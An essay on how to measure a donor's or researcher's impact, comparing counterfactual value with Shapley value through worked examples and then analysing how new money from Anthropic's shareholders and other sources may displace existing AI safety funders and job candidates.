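Research often involves several people trying to solve the same problem without knowing who will succeed. Suppose N people try, each has an independent probability p of succeeding, and a solution is worth V however many of them find it. One person makes a difference only by succeeding when everyone else fails, so that person's counterfactual value is

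p(1 − p)^(N−1) × V

For the Shapley value, Vasco Grilo gives a derivation in the comments on Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, another EA Forum post. Someone who joins k others adds p(1 − p)^k × V. A random order makes every k from 0 to N − 1 equally likely, and the average is

[1 − (1 − p)^N] × V / N

which is the expected value of the whole effort divided equally. With ten people, the results are as follows.

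| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one person succeeds | 9.56% | 99.9% |
| Counterfactual value per person | 0.914% of V | 0.098% of V |
| Shapley value per person | 0.956% of V | 9.99% of V |
| Shapley value ÷ counterfactual value | 1.05 | 102 |

When each person is unlikely to solve a problem, two people rarely both solve it, so the choice of measure hardly matters. But the Shapley value is about a hundred times the counterfactual value when each person has an even chance. The choice therefore matters much more for a crowded, tractable problem, such as building a test that several teams already know how to build, than for a hard problem that nobody may solve.

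### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against a simpler way of sharing credit long before effective altruists took up the Shapley value. His chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" rejects the view that each person produces an equal share of the total. Carter retells two of his cases in *Dilemmas*.

In the First Rescue Mission, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. You are one of five people who could stand on it, but you could instead go elsewhere and save ten others by yourself. If all five stand on the platform, your equal share is 20 lives, which is more than the ten you could save elsewhere. But the other four can save the miners without you, so 110 people are saved if you leave, compared with 100 if you stay.

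In the Second Rescue Mission, you and three others can save 100 people, but only if all four of you take part, and nobody else can help. You could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so on the equal-share view, you should leave. If you do, 50 more people die than if you had stayed.

The Shapley value is more refined than an equal split, but choosing the option that gives you the larger share leads to the same mistakes. In the first case, your Shapley value is 20 if you stay and 10 if you leave. In the second, it is 25 if you stay and 50 if you leave.

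A defender can avoid this by giving every smaller group credit for the best it could have done, including your work elsewhere. In the First Rescue Mission, you add 10 lives to a group of up to two others and 100 to a group of three. You add 10 to the full group of four if you leave and nothing if you stay. Averaging over your five possible places in the order of joining gives 28 for leaving and 26 for staying, so leaving correctly scores higher. In the Second Rescue Mission, the same method gives 62.5 for staying and 50 for leaving.

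This version always gives the better outcome a higher value, because the values of the smaller groups stay fixed and everyone gets an equal share of any increase in the total. But to calculate it, you must first work out how many people will be alive after each choice, and once you know that, you can decide without the Shapley value.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog essay, restates Parfit's argument and answers an objection to it. Suppose each of the four rescuers in the second case could save 50 people alone. If each thinks "I save 100 by joining", they save 100 people together when they could have saved 200 separately. The essay's author replies that this gets the counterfactual wrong. If the others would also go their own way when you leave, your leaving saves 200 people. You should join only if the other three will stay whatever you do, in which case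 joining saves 100 and leaving saves 50. (The essay gives these last figures as 200 and 100, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

The reply is correct for each rescuer, but it doesn't guarantee a good result for the group. If each of the four rightly expects the other three to stay, all four stay, and 100 people die who could have lived. Each has judged their own impact correctly, but they needed to agree on a plan, and separate counterfactual reasoning doesn't give them one.

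### Does maximising Shapley value maximise the total?

Sempere thinks the Shapley value does provide such a plan. He imagines 20 people who can either join a project worth 100, which needs all of them, or work alone on projects worth 10 each. Each person's share of the joint project is 5, so people who maximise their Shapley value work alone and produce a total of 200. He expects people who maximise counterfactual impact to join the project and produce 100.

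They would all join only if each expected the other 19 to join. If each expected the others to work alone, joining would achieve nothing, so they would work alone and also produce 200. But if 19 people have irrevocably joined, the last person adds 100 by joining and 10 by working alone. Someone who compares a share of 5 with a share of 10 would work alone, and the total would be 10 instead of 100.

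He also claims that, in general, if everyone optimises for Shapley value per dollar, the total is as large as it can be. His informal proof treats each dollar as a separate agent and funds projects in order of their Shapley value per dollar. This assumes that the order stays the same as money is allocated. But the Shapley value of a dollar depends on what the other dollars are doing, as it does in his example of AMF and DFID. Suppose AMF could instead spend its $1 million on something worth $800,000 of nets. DFID would then buy nets, and the total would be $1.3 million rather than $1.25 million. AMF's Shapley value would fall from $875,000 to $800,000, so maximising it would lead AMF to choose the worse outcome. Counterfactual impact ranks the options correctly, with $800,000 for the alternative and $750,000 for the nets.

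A commenter on Manheim's post found another counterexample. Three groups can each attempt a project at a cost of 2, with a 50% chance of producing something worth 8. The net value is 2 with either one or two attempts, but only 1 with three, because the third attempt raises the chance of success from 75% to 87.5%, which is worth 1 and costs 2. Yet each group has a positive Shapley value of one-third, so all three go ahead. Grilo replied that a positive value shows only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that groups should compare it with their other options, but in this example doing nothing is the better choice for the third group.

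The problem is more obvious when someone else will almost certainly pay. Suppose $5,000 would save three lives at one charity, which has no use for more than that, but there is a 99.9% chance that another donor will provide it regardless. At a second charity, $5,000 would save one life and nobody else will give. If we count the other donor as a partner, a gift to the first charity has a Shapley value of about 1.5 lives, compared with one life for a gift to the second. But giving to the first charity saves only 0.003 more lives, on average, than not giving.

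Shapley values can even give a positive share of credit to someone who does harm. Another commenter on Manheim's post wondered whether this might happen with the bystander who pushes the paramedics aside, and with some numbers it does. Suppose the paramedics' treatment is worth 100 and the bystander's is worth 60. The bystander adds 60 when counted first and subtracts 40 when counted second, so the average is +10, even though the patient would have been better off without the bystander.

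### Who counts as a single actor

A Shapley value depends on how the person calculating it lists the contributors. Sempere imagines an Indian state of 10 million people whose government spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them. A charity spends $100,000 on reminders and raises the figure to 35%, which is 500,000 more people. If the government counts as one actor, the charity gets half the credit for the increase, or 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies and vaccination depends on all of them, the charity gets an eleventh, or about 45,000 vaccinations at $2.20 each.

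The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations in both cases, at $0.20 each. Sempere points out that the charity looks more cost-effective than the government under either grouping. But merely grouping the government differently raises the charity's apparent cost per vaccination by a factor of 5.5, which could easily change its ranking against a charity in another field.

Organisations could also exploit the rule if funders paid them by Shapley value. When a project needs two organisations, each gets half. If one splits into two bodies that are both essential, those two together collect two-thirds for the same work.

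*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* raises a similar difficulty about who counts as an actor. A donor could pay $100 to a person who delivers life-saving medicine or to a robot that delivers the same medicine. If only people count as actors, the donor gets twice as much credit for paying the robot, though the patient survives either way. AI safety groups that use AI agents for part of their research would also have to decide whether to count the agents, but their decision wouldn't change how much research gets done.

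### The case for cooperation

Manheim defends the Shapley value because he thinks counterfactual reasoning makes effective altruists worse partners. He objects to their hoping that "non-EA money" will pay for something so that the movement can keep its own funds for other projects. In his view, GiveWell treats another malaria funder as an opponent when it estimates how much that funder would have given, although both want fewer malaria deaths.

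Manheim's main example is the race for a Covid vaccine. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a particular team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%. These chances add up to 37.5% across the three teams, but the chance of at least one vaccine is 87.5%. Manheim worries that funders who relied on the 12.5% would invest too little. If a working vaccine were worth three times the cost of an attempt, each team would expect to add only 0.375 times its cost in value, so none would start.

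A commenter replied that the 12.5% figure applies only if the other two teams go ahead. If they drop out, the remaining team's contribution rises to 50%, which is worth 1.5 times its cost, so it should start. Deciding by Shapley value also fails here, because each team's share is 87.5% divided by three, or about 29%, which is worth only 0.875 times its cost. All three teams would stay out, although one attempt would have been worthwhile.

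Manheim has a better argument about timing. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested using the Shapley value only while other people's decisions are still "live", and treating commitments they have already made as fixed. This resolves the cases of the 19 people who have irrevocably joined and the donor who will almost certainly pay. Manheim accepts the distinction but thinks that for a large funder, other people's decisions are nearly always live. Even a funder that decides last this year influences what others will do next year, once they have learned how it behaves.

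Suppose two foundations both want a testing team to exist, and each holds back because it expects the other to pay. Each is right that its grant would add little if the other paid, but the team may get no funding. Other commenters on Manheim's post saw this as a reason to estimate counterfactuals more carefully, including how other funders will react in later years. If the foundations share goals, they can also talk and choose the plan with the best total. They then act as a single decision-maker, for whom Shapley value and counterfactual impact are the same.

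Manheim had called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations where people cooperate. After the discussion, he agreed that it was the wrong tool and edited his post, but he stood by his complaint about how effective altruists treat other funders. He replied that telling people to model counterfactuals better amounts to telling them to get the right answer, and doesn't explain how to cooperate with funders whose plans they don't know.

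### Choosing an action and assigning credit

Much of the dispute comes from using one number both to choose actions and to assign credit. The philosopher Leif Wenar criticised MacAskill's claim that a donor saves a life by paying for bed nets, asking whether the inventors of the nets and the mother who hangs one over her child also deserve credit. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* treats this as the error that Parfit exposed. A commenter disagreed, arguing that Wenar was asking how to divide credit fairly, while Parfit was asking which action to choose. The mother can deserve much of the credit even if the child would have died without the donation.

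The evidence favours choosing an action by comparing total outcomes, including other people's likely reactions. The Shapley value is more useful once a group has decided what to do or has finished doing it. Two foundations that both have to contribute can use it to split the cost of a testing team. A prize fund that rewards past safety research can use it to avoid paying out more than the research was worth. The organisations would first have to agree on who counts as one contributor.

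Shares of blame don't have to add up to the total harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it freely. The releases do 10 million units of damage, and any one of them would have done the same damage alone. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, while the Shapley value makes each responsible for 1 million units. Eggleston (2003) notes in *Does Participation Matter?* that when several people each do enough to cause an injury, American courts hold each of them liable for all of it.

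Eggleston argues that Parfit gave conflicting answers about whether taking part in something matters morally when one's own part makes no difference. If it does matter, each of the ten people acted wrongly by releasing the model, even though the other nine would have done the same damage. But then a fifth rescuer would also have some reason to stand on a platform that already holds four. Eggleston answers that participation can be one consideration among several, so the rescuer can give it some weight and still leave to save the other ten people.

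## Does new money for AI safety displace other funders?

We can model the earlier case, where two foundations each wait for the other to pay, as a game. Suppose an AI safety group needs $1 million and either foundation would be willing to pay all of it. You run one of the foundations, and you value the group's work at 10 units and your next-best grant at 7. You value the other foundation's next-best grant at only 3, because you disagree with some of its priorities.

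| What happens | Group's work | Your next-best grant | Their next-best grant | Total, by your values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You fill the gap | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| They fill the gap | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Neither does | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| You split it equally | 10 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 15 |

The other foundation faces the same choice in reverse, since it values its own next grant at 7 and yours at 3. Each wants the other to pay, so both wait. If they wait too long, the group closes and both end up with 10, the worst result in the table.

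Waiting can still be worth the risk. Let p be the probability that the other foundation will pay if you don't. Filling the gap now gives you 13 units for certain, while waiting gives you an average of 17p + 10(1 − p), which is higher once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. The formula for net efficacy gives the same threshold. With a gross effect of 10 units, d = p and v = 0.3, your grant adds 10(1 − 0.7p) units, which is less than the 7 units from your next-best grant once p exceeds 3/7.

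Now suppose both foundations decide at the same moment, and split the cost if both offer to pay. If each offers with a probability of 60%, neither can do better by changing its own probability. But there is a 16% chance that neither pays, and each foundation gets 14.2 on average. Each would get 15 if they agreed to split the cost.

The conflict arises because the two foundations disagree about what to fund next. If you valued the other foundation's next grant at 7, the total would be 17 whoever paid, and you would have no reason to wait.

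If the other foundation will pay half only when somebody else pays the other half, your grant creates leverage instead of funging. Your $500,000 then secures the group's 10 units, but the other foundation's half would have produced 1.5 units elsewhere. Your grant therefore adds 8.5 units, compared with 3.5 if you spent the money on your own next-best grant.

### Remedies for the giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* illustrates this problem with two donors, Alice and Bob, who each lose by telling the other their plans. Its ideal solution is for them to be honest and pay half each. In a comment on the post, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that if Alice and Bob have similar values, one could fund the charity while both look for the best use of the other donor's money.

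GiveWell faced this problem in 2014, when a donor privately told its staff that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million that year, and the donor wanted it to get as close to $8.3 million as possible. If GiveWell had acted fully on this information, it would have directed $1 million from other donors elsewhere, and SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million. The donor's $1 million therefore added $500,000 to SCI's income, so GiveWell and the donor had in effect negotiated a displacement share of 0.5.

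The larger difficulty was how to coordinate with thousands of small donors. GiveWell was advising Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which could have filled every gap at GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies:

- **Funging.** Good Ventures waits until small donors have given and then fills whatever gap is left. The charities get all they need, but small donors only save Good Ventures money, and in time they may stop giving.
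- **Matching.** Good Ventures gives a dollar for every dollar from small donors. Their gifts count double, but their choices then decide how much Good Ventures gives and to which charities.
- **Splitting.** Good Ventures pays a fixed share whatever anybody else does. Small donors' gifts count in full, but part of the gap may stay open.

GiveWell chose splitting that year, except that it wanted Good Ventures to cover in full the $24.9 million of needs GiveWell considered most urgent. It recommended that Good Ventures give about $44.4 million, half the total funding gap at charities that were good enough and suited to small donors. The policy lasted one year, and from 2016 Good Ventures set its giving to these charities based on its own overall budget.

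The 50% share was hard to defend as fair. Ben Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected that GiveWell was treating small donors as opponents before they had done anything to deserve it, and that a foundation of Good Ventures' size should pay more than 80%. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that he expected small donors to give more over time, but more slowly if a foundation always filled the gap. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, which quotes the exchange, concludes that either splitting is wrong or 50% is probably not the best ratio.

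Karnofsky also discussed the question with the economist Nageeb Ali. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali had not seen splitting before but found it defensible, because the large donor moves first and gives everyone else a clear target. They also discussed a mixture of splitting and funging. Suppose a charity needs $10 million. Good Ventures pays $5 million, small donors give $2 million, and Good Ventures then covers half of the remaining $3 million, bringing the total to $8.5 million. An extra $100,000 from a small donor would reduce the final top-up by $50,000, so d is 0.5.

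Another version guarantees that the charity will reach at least 80% of its target. Here d is 1 as long as small donors give less than $3 million in total, because each dollar from them replaces a dollar of the top-up. Above $3 million, d is zero. A small donor can't know whether the total will exceed $3 million.

### Software for splitting the bill

AI safety funders have tried to replace these negotiations with software. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the S-process. Each recommender enters a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows. Tallinn enters similar curves showing how much he trusts each recommender with the next dollar. The software then allocates the money in small steps. At each step, it gives the next sum to the recommender whose curve from Tallinn is highest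 at that point, and assigns it to the applicant where that recommender thinks it would do the most good. The recommenders discuss the results and adjust their curves before Tallinn makes the final decision.

SFF also pays some applicants early, through "speculation grants", and deducts the money from any later award. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes two cases with very different results. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, received $1.12 million early and a final recommendation of about $1.62 million. The early money displaced later money dollar for dollar, so it added only speed and certainty. A laboratory at the Australian National University received $480,000 early and a final recommendation of only $32,000. If the recommenders would have recommended the same $32,000 without the early grant, that grant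 displaced later money equal to about 7% of its value. In both cases the displaced money went back to the same funder, which had nothing to gain by waiting.

Funders with different priorities need a rule for sharing costs. *Lightcone Commons*, the announcement of a grant platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, proposes that funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one wants to give up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder covers the rest. Each funder can see the planned grants before committing, and can revise its own if another funder changes theirs.

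This rule shares the cost but doesn't prevent displacement. Suppose the less keen funder has a budget of $2 million and the keener one has $1 million. The keener funder pays a third of the first $100,000 and all of the next $50,000, for a total of about $83,300. The project gets $50,000 more than it would have from the other funder alone, so d is 0.4. The other funder has an extra $33,300 for its next choice.

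### Who pays for AI safety now

The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gets most of its money from Good Ventures. Other funders include Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit; Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt; Manifund, an open platform for small grants; and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun to make grants. The sums below are for AI safety and date from mid-2026. Many are best guesses from public information.

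| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Rough estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from grants so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Stated plan |
| SFF | 35 | 30 | Middle of an announced range |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Estimate |
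| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Stated plan |

The columns total about $540 million and $1.8 billion, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about three-quarters to a little over half.

Two of the 2026 figures look too high. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it through GiveWell's recommended charities. The remaining $1 billion or so has to cover AI, farm animal welfare and scientific research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's range of $20 million to $40 million includes rounds for climate change and animal welfare. If Coefficient Giving spent $600 million on AI safety, its share of the total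 would be about 43%.

Governments and companies also fund some research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has raised £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applicants, and the institute has announced 60 grantees. Demand for funding is clearly high, though many of the other applicants may not have deserved it.

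### The case that displacement is low

In October 2025, shortly before taking its current name, Coefficient Giving claimed that it could typically direct outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant (the last one worth making within its budget). Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives four reasons.

First, Good Ventures declines to fund some work, such as that of certain conservative AI policy groups. A new donor can't displace money that Good Ventures would never have given. Second, policy groups benefit from having several funders. A European group is more persuasive if it has European donors, and many organisations want less than half their money to come from any one source. Third, a dominant funder misses some opportunities. Coefficient Giving says it was slow to increase its funding for technical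 safety research, and is glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already supporting some. Fourth, the whole field is short of money. Philanthropists spent roughly 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024.

The second reason can turn displacement into leverage. If a group will accept only half its budget from Good Ventures, each outside dollar lets Good Ventures give about one dollar more. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match, and it has occasionally offered formal ones too. But the match is worth less than it sounds, because Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something else. Let m be the value of a dollar to the group, relative to Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar then achieves

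m + m − 1 = 2m − 1

The match magnifies a group's advantage over the marginal grant, so if the group is no better than that grant, m is 1 and the match adds nothing. Matching alone would reach 2 to 5 times the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant only if m were between 1.5 and 3.

The article doesn't explain how Coefficient Giving arrived at 2 to 5, and the organisation has an interest in attracting donors. It advises more than 20 people who give to AI safety and invites anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. But in making the claim, it admits that its main funder leaves better grants unmade, and it also recommends two rival advisers. One of SFF's recommenders reached a similar figure after the 2024 round, estimating that groups outside Good Ventures' scope had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to get funded. This estimate lends the claim some support, although the recommender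 and Coefficient Giving's staff belong to the same small community and may share assumptions.

A shortage of grantmakers also keeps displacement low. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, as its staff tripled to three grant investigators. One of the organisation's grantmakers judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team had been missing good projects for lack of time to assess them. A donor who funds a small project that nobody at a large foundation has had time to consider probably displaces very little.

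But the absence of other funders can also be a warning. Some projects have no second offer because several funders judged them harmful. For such a project, d in the formula may be zero while g is negative. When each funder can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether the project goes ahead, and that funder may be the one who overestimated its value the most. A donor drawn to neglected projects should find out whether other funders missed them or rejected them.

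The estimate of 2 to 5 is also based on conditions in October 2025. If Longview and the OpenAI Foundation have since funded some of the best projects that Good Ventures declined, the advantage of the next outside dollar will have shrunk.

### The case that displacement is high

In at least one case, new money for AI safety displaced another funder's money dollar for dollar, according to someone involved who asked to remain anonymous. An AI safety project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy in late 2022 or early 2023 when it received $200,000 from SFF's speculation grants. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower version of the project's budget, minus the $200,000.

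An early version of the story accused Open Philanthropy of breaking a promise, but the person who had raised the matter withdrew that accusation after learning that the SFF money had come first. The remaining complaint was about who got to choose how the money was spent. SFF had paid for something Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded, which left Open Philanthropy with $200,000 for other things it liked, so the SFF grant was not wasted. The two funders had not discussed it.

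Some people thought this was reasonable. One researcher had taken a smaller grant from another funder while Open Philanthropy was considering an application, and Open Philanthropy paid only the difference. The grant covered a salary for a fixed period of research, so the researcher had no use for more. A funder may also think that a project will do well on $100,000 but try to grow too fast on $200,000, which is a good reason to cut its own grant when someone else pays.

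An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that withdrawing the full amount after agreeing to fund something is generally bad practice. Doing it habitually gives applicants a reason to hide their other offers and smaller funders a reason to avoid anything Open Philanthropy might support. A grantmaker from another fund suggested a compromise in which each funder pays half of what it would have given alone. If one would give $100,000 and the other $150,000, the project would get $125,000, compared with $150,000 under the rule in *Lightcone Commons*.

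Displacement of this kind will probably become more common as funders share more information. Lightcone Commons has imported applications from other funds and lets evaluators share their assessments with all participating funders. A funder that can see another will pay for a project can move its own money elsewhere before the grants go out. That raises d, but it also raises v, since the funder has a list of assessed projects ready for the money it saves. If two funders don't coordinate, d might be lower only because both paid for a project that needed just one of them.

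### Why some donors keep giving when others pay

Economists call this displacement crowd-out. In the simplest model, donors care only about how much a charity receives in total, so when someone else gives a dollar, they give nearly a dollar less. Actual donors often have other motives. Ali told GiveWell that much of the economic literature of the previous 30 years had found a "warm glow" from giving personally, and that later work had stressed the wish to look generous. Donors with these motives have less reason to give less when others give.

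Ali also warned that displacement can take years to appear. When the rules change in laboratory games where players contribute to a common pot, the players move only gradually towards what self-interest predicts. He expected the same of small donors if Good Ventures always filled the gap. They might keep giving for a couple of years before realising that their gifts made no difference. A study that followed them for only one year after such a change could therefore underestimate the displacement.

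These findings apply to some AI safety funders more than others. Professional grantmakers come closest to the simple model, because their job is to ask what would happen without their grant. They also talk to each other, so they can react within weeks. A member of the public who donates to a safety group each December is unlikely to know or care what Coefficient Giving has done. A new grant should therefore displace more money from specialist foundations than from the public.

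A grant can also displace other donations by leading the group that receives it to fundraise less. A director who has just received $2 million may cancel the autumn fundraising campaign, so people who would have given are never asked. A donor who wants to avoid this can ask how the grant would change the group's fundraising plans.

### What Anthropic's shareholders have pledged and paid

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. Many of its staff have ties to effective altruism, so AI safety groups expect some of them to become donors.

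KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match their gifts. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. At KQED's $1.5 trillion valuation, the founders' pledges would be worth roughly $150 billion if their percentage stakes had stayed the same, and the company's 5% would be worth $75 billion.

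The payments on record are far smaller. Transformer's March article lists $20 million from Anthropic to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and $401,250 from Anthropic employees to four candidates' campaigns. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg found a large charitable expense in the figures the company gave prospective investors. But the expense was non-cash, so it doesn't show that a charity has money to spend.

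The rest may take a long time to arrive. Insiders at a newly listed company commonly have to wait months to sell their shares. American tax rules limit how much a donor can deduct in a year, which encourages people to spread large gifts over several years. Donors can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives an immediate tax deduction even though the money can stay in it indefinitely. Some employees could have given earlier. Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, but buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers.

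The pledges are also not legally binding, and AI safety groups have lost promised money before. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with the fund through which its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised them large grants. Some people who had already left their jobs to start safety organisations then had to compete for much less money. Anthropic earns real revenue, so nobody should have to return its employees' gifts as some of FTX's grantees did, but the gifts will shrink if the share price falls.

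Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. According to The Next Web, this is close to an earlier projection, which assumed that Anthropic's founders and employees and the OpenAI Foundation held about $370 billion in charitable assets and would pay out 10% each year. Most of the $40 billion will probably go to causes other than AI safety, but 5% of it would be $2 billion a year, more than the whole field expects to receive in 2026.

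### Giving before or after the money arrives

Jeff Kaufman argued in December 2025 that donors who share the outlook of Anthropic's staff should give sooner. He imagined a charity that will get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's income by 9% if given this year but by only 1% if given next year. If equal percentage increases in income do about the same amount of good, that $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year. Kaufman added that charities take time to grow, so early money can prepare them to use the later money well.

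One reply was that large funders could also anticipate the new money, so they should already have shifted spending earlier until a dollar did about as much good in one year as in the next. That would leave little advantage to giving early. The reply assumes that those funders can speed up their spending. Coefficient Giving's technical team was short of staff, so it probably couldn't have made this shift in full.

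Other replies doubted that the money would come. One commenter put the chance of a share sale by the end of 2028 at 30%, and another expected many employees to become less generous as they got richer. The share sale has now happened, but that doesn't settle whether employees will become less generous.

An early gift adds less if the project would later have received the new money anyway. If a donor funds a team from January 2027 that Anthropic's employees would have funded from January 2028, the gift adds one year of the team's work, and after that it frees the employees' money for something else. That year may still be very valuable if powerful AI arrives soon, but the donor should compare it with what the same gift would add to a project that the employees would never fund.

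A large funder whose money is displaced may also save it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, asked how much good Good Ventures' "last dollar" would do, meaning the money it saves now and spends at the very end. He imagined four independent ways that Good Ventures might find a use five times as good as GiveWell's top charities, each with a 10% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and that chance alone makes the last dollar worth 1.7 times as much as a dollar given to those charities today. He called the conclusion tentative and unstable. If it was right, v was above 1 at those charities, and displacing Good Ventures from them did more good than adding to what it gave.

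Saving is riskier for AI safety, because the money is useful only if someone spends it before the danger has passed. If a foundation plans to spend over 30 years and the critical decisions about AI come within five, most of the money it saves will arrive too late, and v will be low. A donor deciding whether to fund a project before such a foundation does should ask when the foundation would spend the money it saved, as well as what it would spend it on.

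The new money will also favour some kinds of work over others. Transformer expects much of it to go to technical research, safety tests and practical policy work, and little to groups such as PauseAI that want to halt AI development. Some people in the field already say that research has plenty of money while political advocacy is short of it. This is partly because American private foundations can't pay for election campaigns and face tight limits on funding lobbying, and because gifts to lobbying organisations aren't tax-deductible. One person making this argument was setting up a service to advise donors on neglected areas, and so had an interest in the conclusion.

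The claim is plausible for groups that oppose the AI companies, but less so for political work in general. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action is more than half of what SFF gave in 2025, so a donor who supports the same candidates may be adding to a well-funded campaign. A donation to a group that wants a pause is likely to displace less, since neither Anthropic's employees nor Good Ventures is likely to fund such a group. Whether the donation does any good then depends on whether a pause is a good idea and whether the group can help bring one about.

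Some research groups can't take the new money either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has also turned down other gifts to protect its reputation for impartiality. A donor with no ties to the industry can give to METR without displacing any of the money it refuses. Such a gift also depends less on AI share prices, and a fall in those prices could cut the budgets of many other safety groups at the same time.

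## Would someone else have filled the researcher's post?

Much of the new money for AI safety will pay salaries, so the people who take those jobs face the same problem as the donors who fund them. How much a new hire adds depends on how long the post would otherwise have stayed empty, how good the runner-up is, and what the runner-up does instead.

Let q be the share of the time that someone else would have filled the post, and let r be the value of that person's work as a fraction of yours. The displacement share d is then q × r, and the fraction of your work that is a real gain is

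1 − q × r × (1 − v)

Suppose a job lasts two years. Without you, the employer would have searched for another six months (q = 0.75) and then hired someone 80% as good (r = 0.8), so d = 0.6. If the runner-up has nothing else useful to do, 40% of your work is a gain. If the runner-up finds work half as valuable as what they would have done in the post, the gain is 70%.

Job-seekers rarely know q or r, so they tend to guess from the number of applicants, which can be misleading.

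### What a low acceptance rate can mean

Suppose two training programmes each receive 1,000 applications for 30 places. At the first, 300 applicants could do the work well, so if one fellow withdraws, someone almost as good takes their place. At the second, only 25 applicants could do it, so the programme leaves five places empty, and if a fellow withdraws, a sixth stays empty. The acceptance rates are 3% and 2.5%, so the second programme looks slightly more competitive even though it has nobody to replace a fellow who withdraws.

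Acceptance rates also exaggerate the competition when the same people apply everywhere. If 1,000 people all apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 100 places, every programme accepts 10% of its applicants even though there are enough places for everyone.

Some of the most detailed data come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2,210 people completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier, and about 120 got offers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 EA Forum post, puts the acceptance rate at many other research fellowships below 3%.

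MATS is more like the first programme in the example than the second. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted an offer for summer 2026, and that others whom mentors had ranked lower were on a waiting list.

MATS also has trouble telling its best applicants apart. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three successive cohorts, the applications explained about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS summarizes this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. At 26%, the correlation is about 0.5, so a fellow whose predicted rating was one standard deviation higher would, on average, be rated half a standard deviation higher by their mentor. The difference between the last person to get an offer and the first person on the waiting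 list is probably much smaller.

MATS describes fine-grained ranking within the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork". The top fifth in summer 2026 was about 440 people, so at least 320 of them got no offer.

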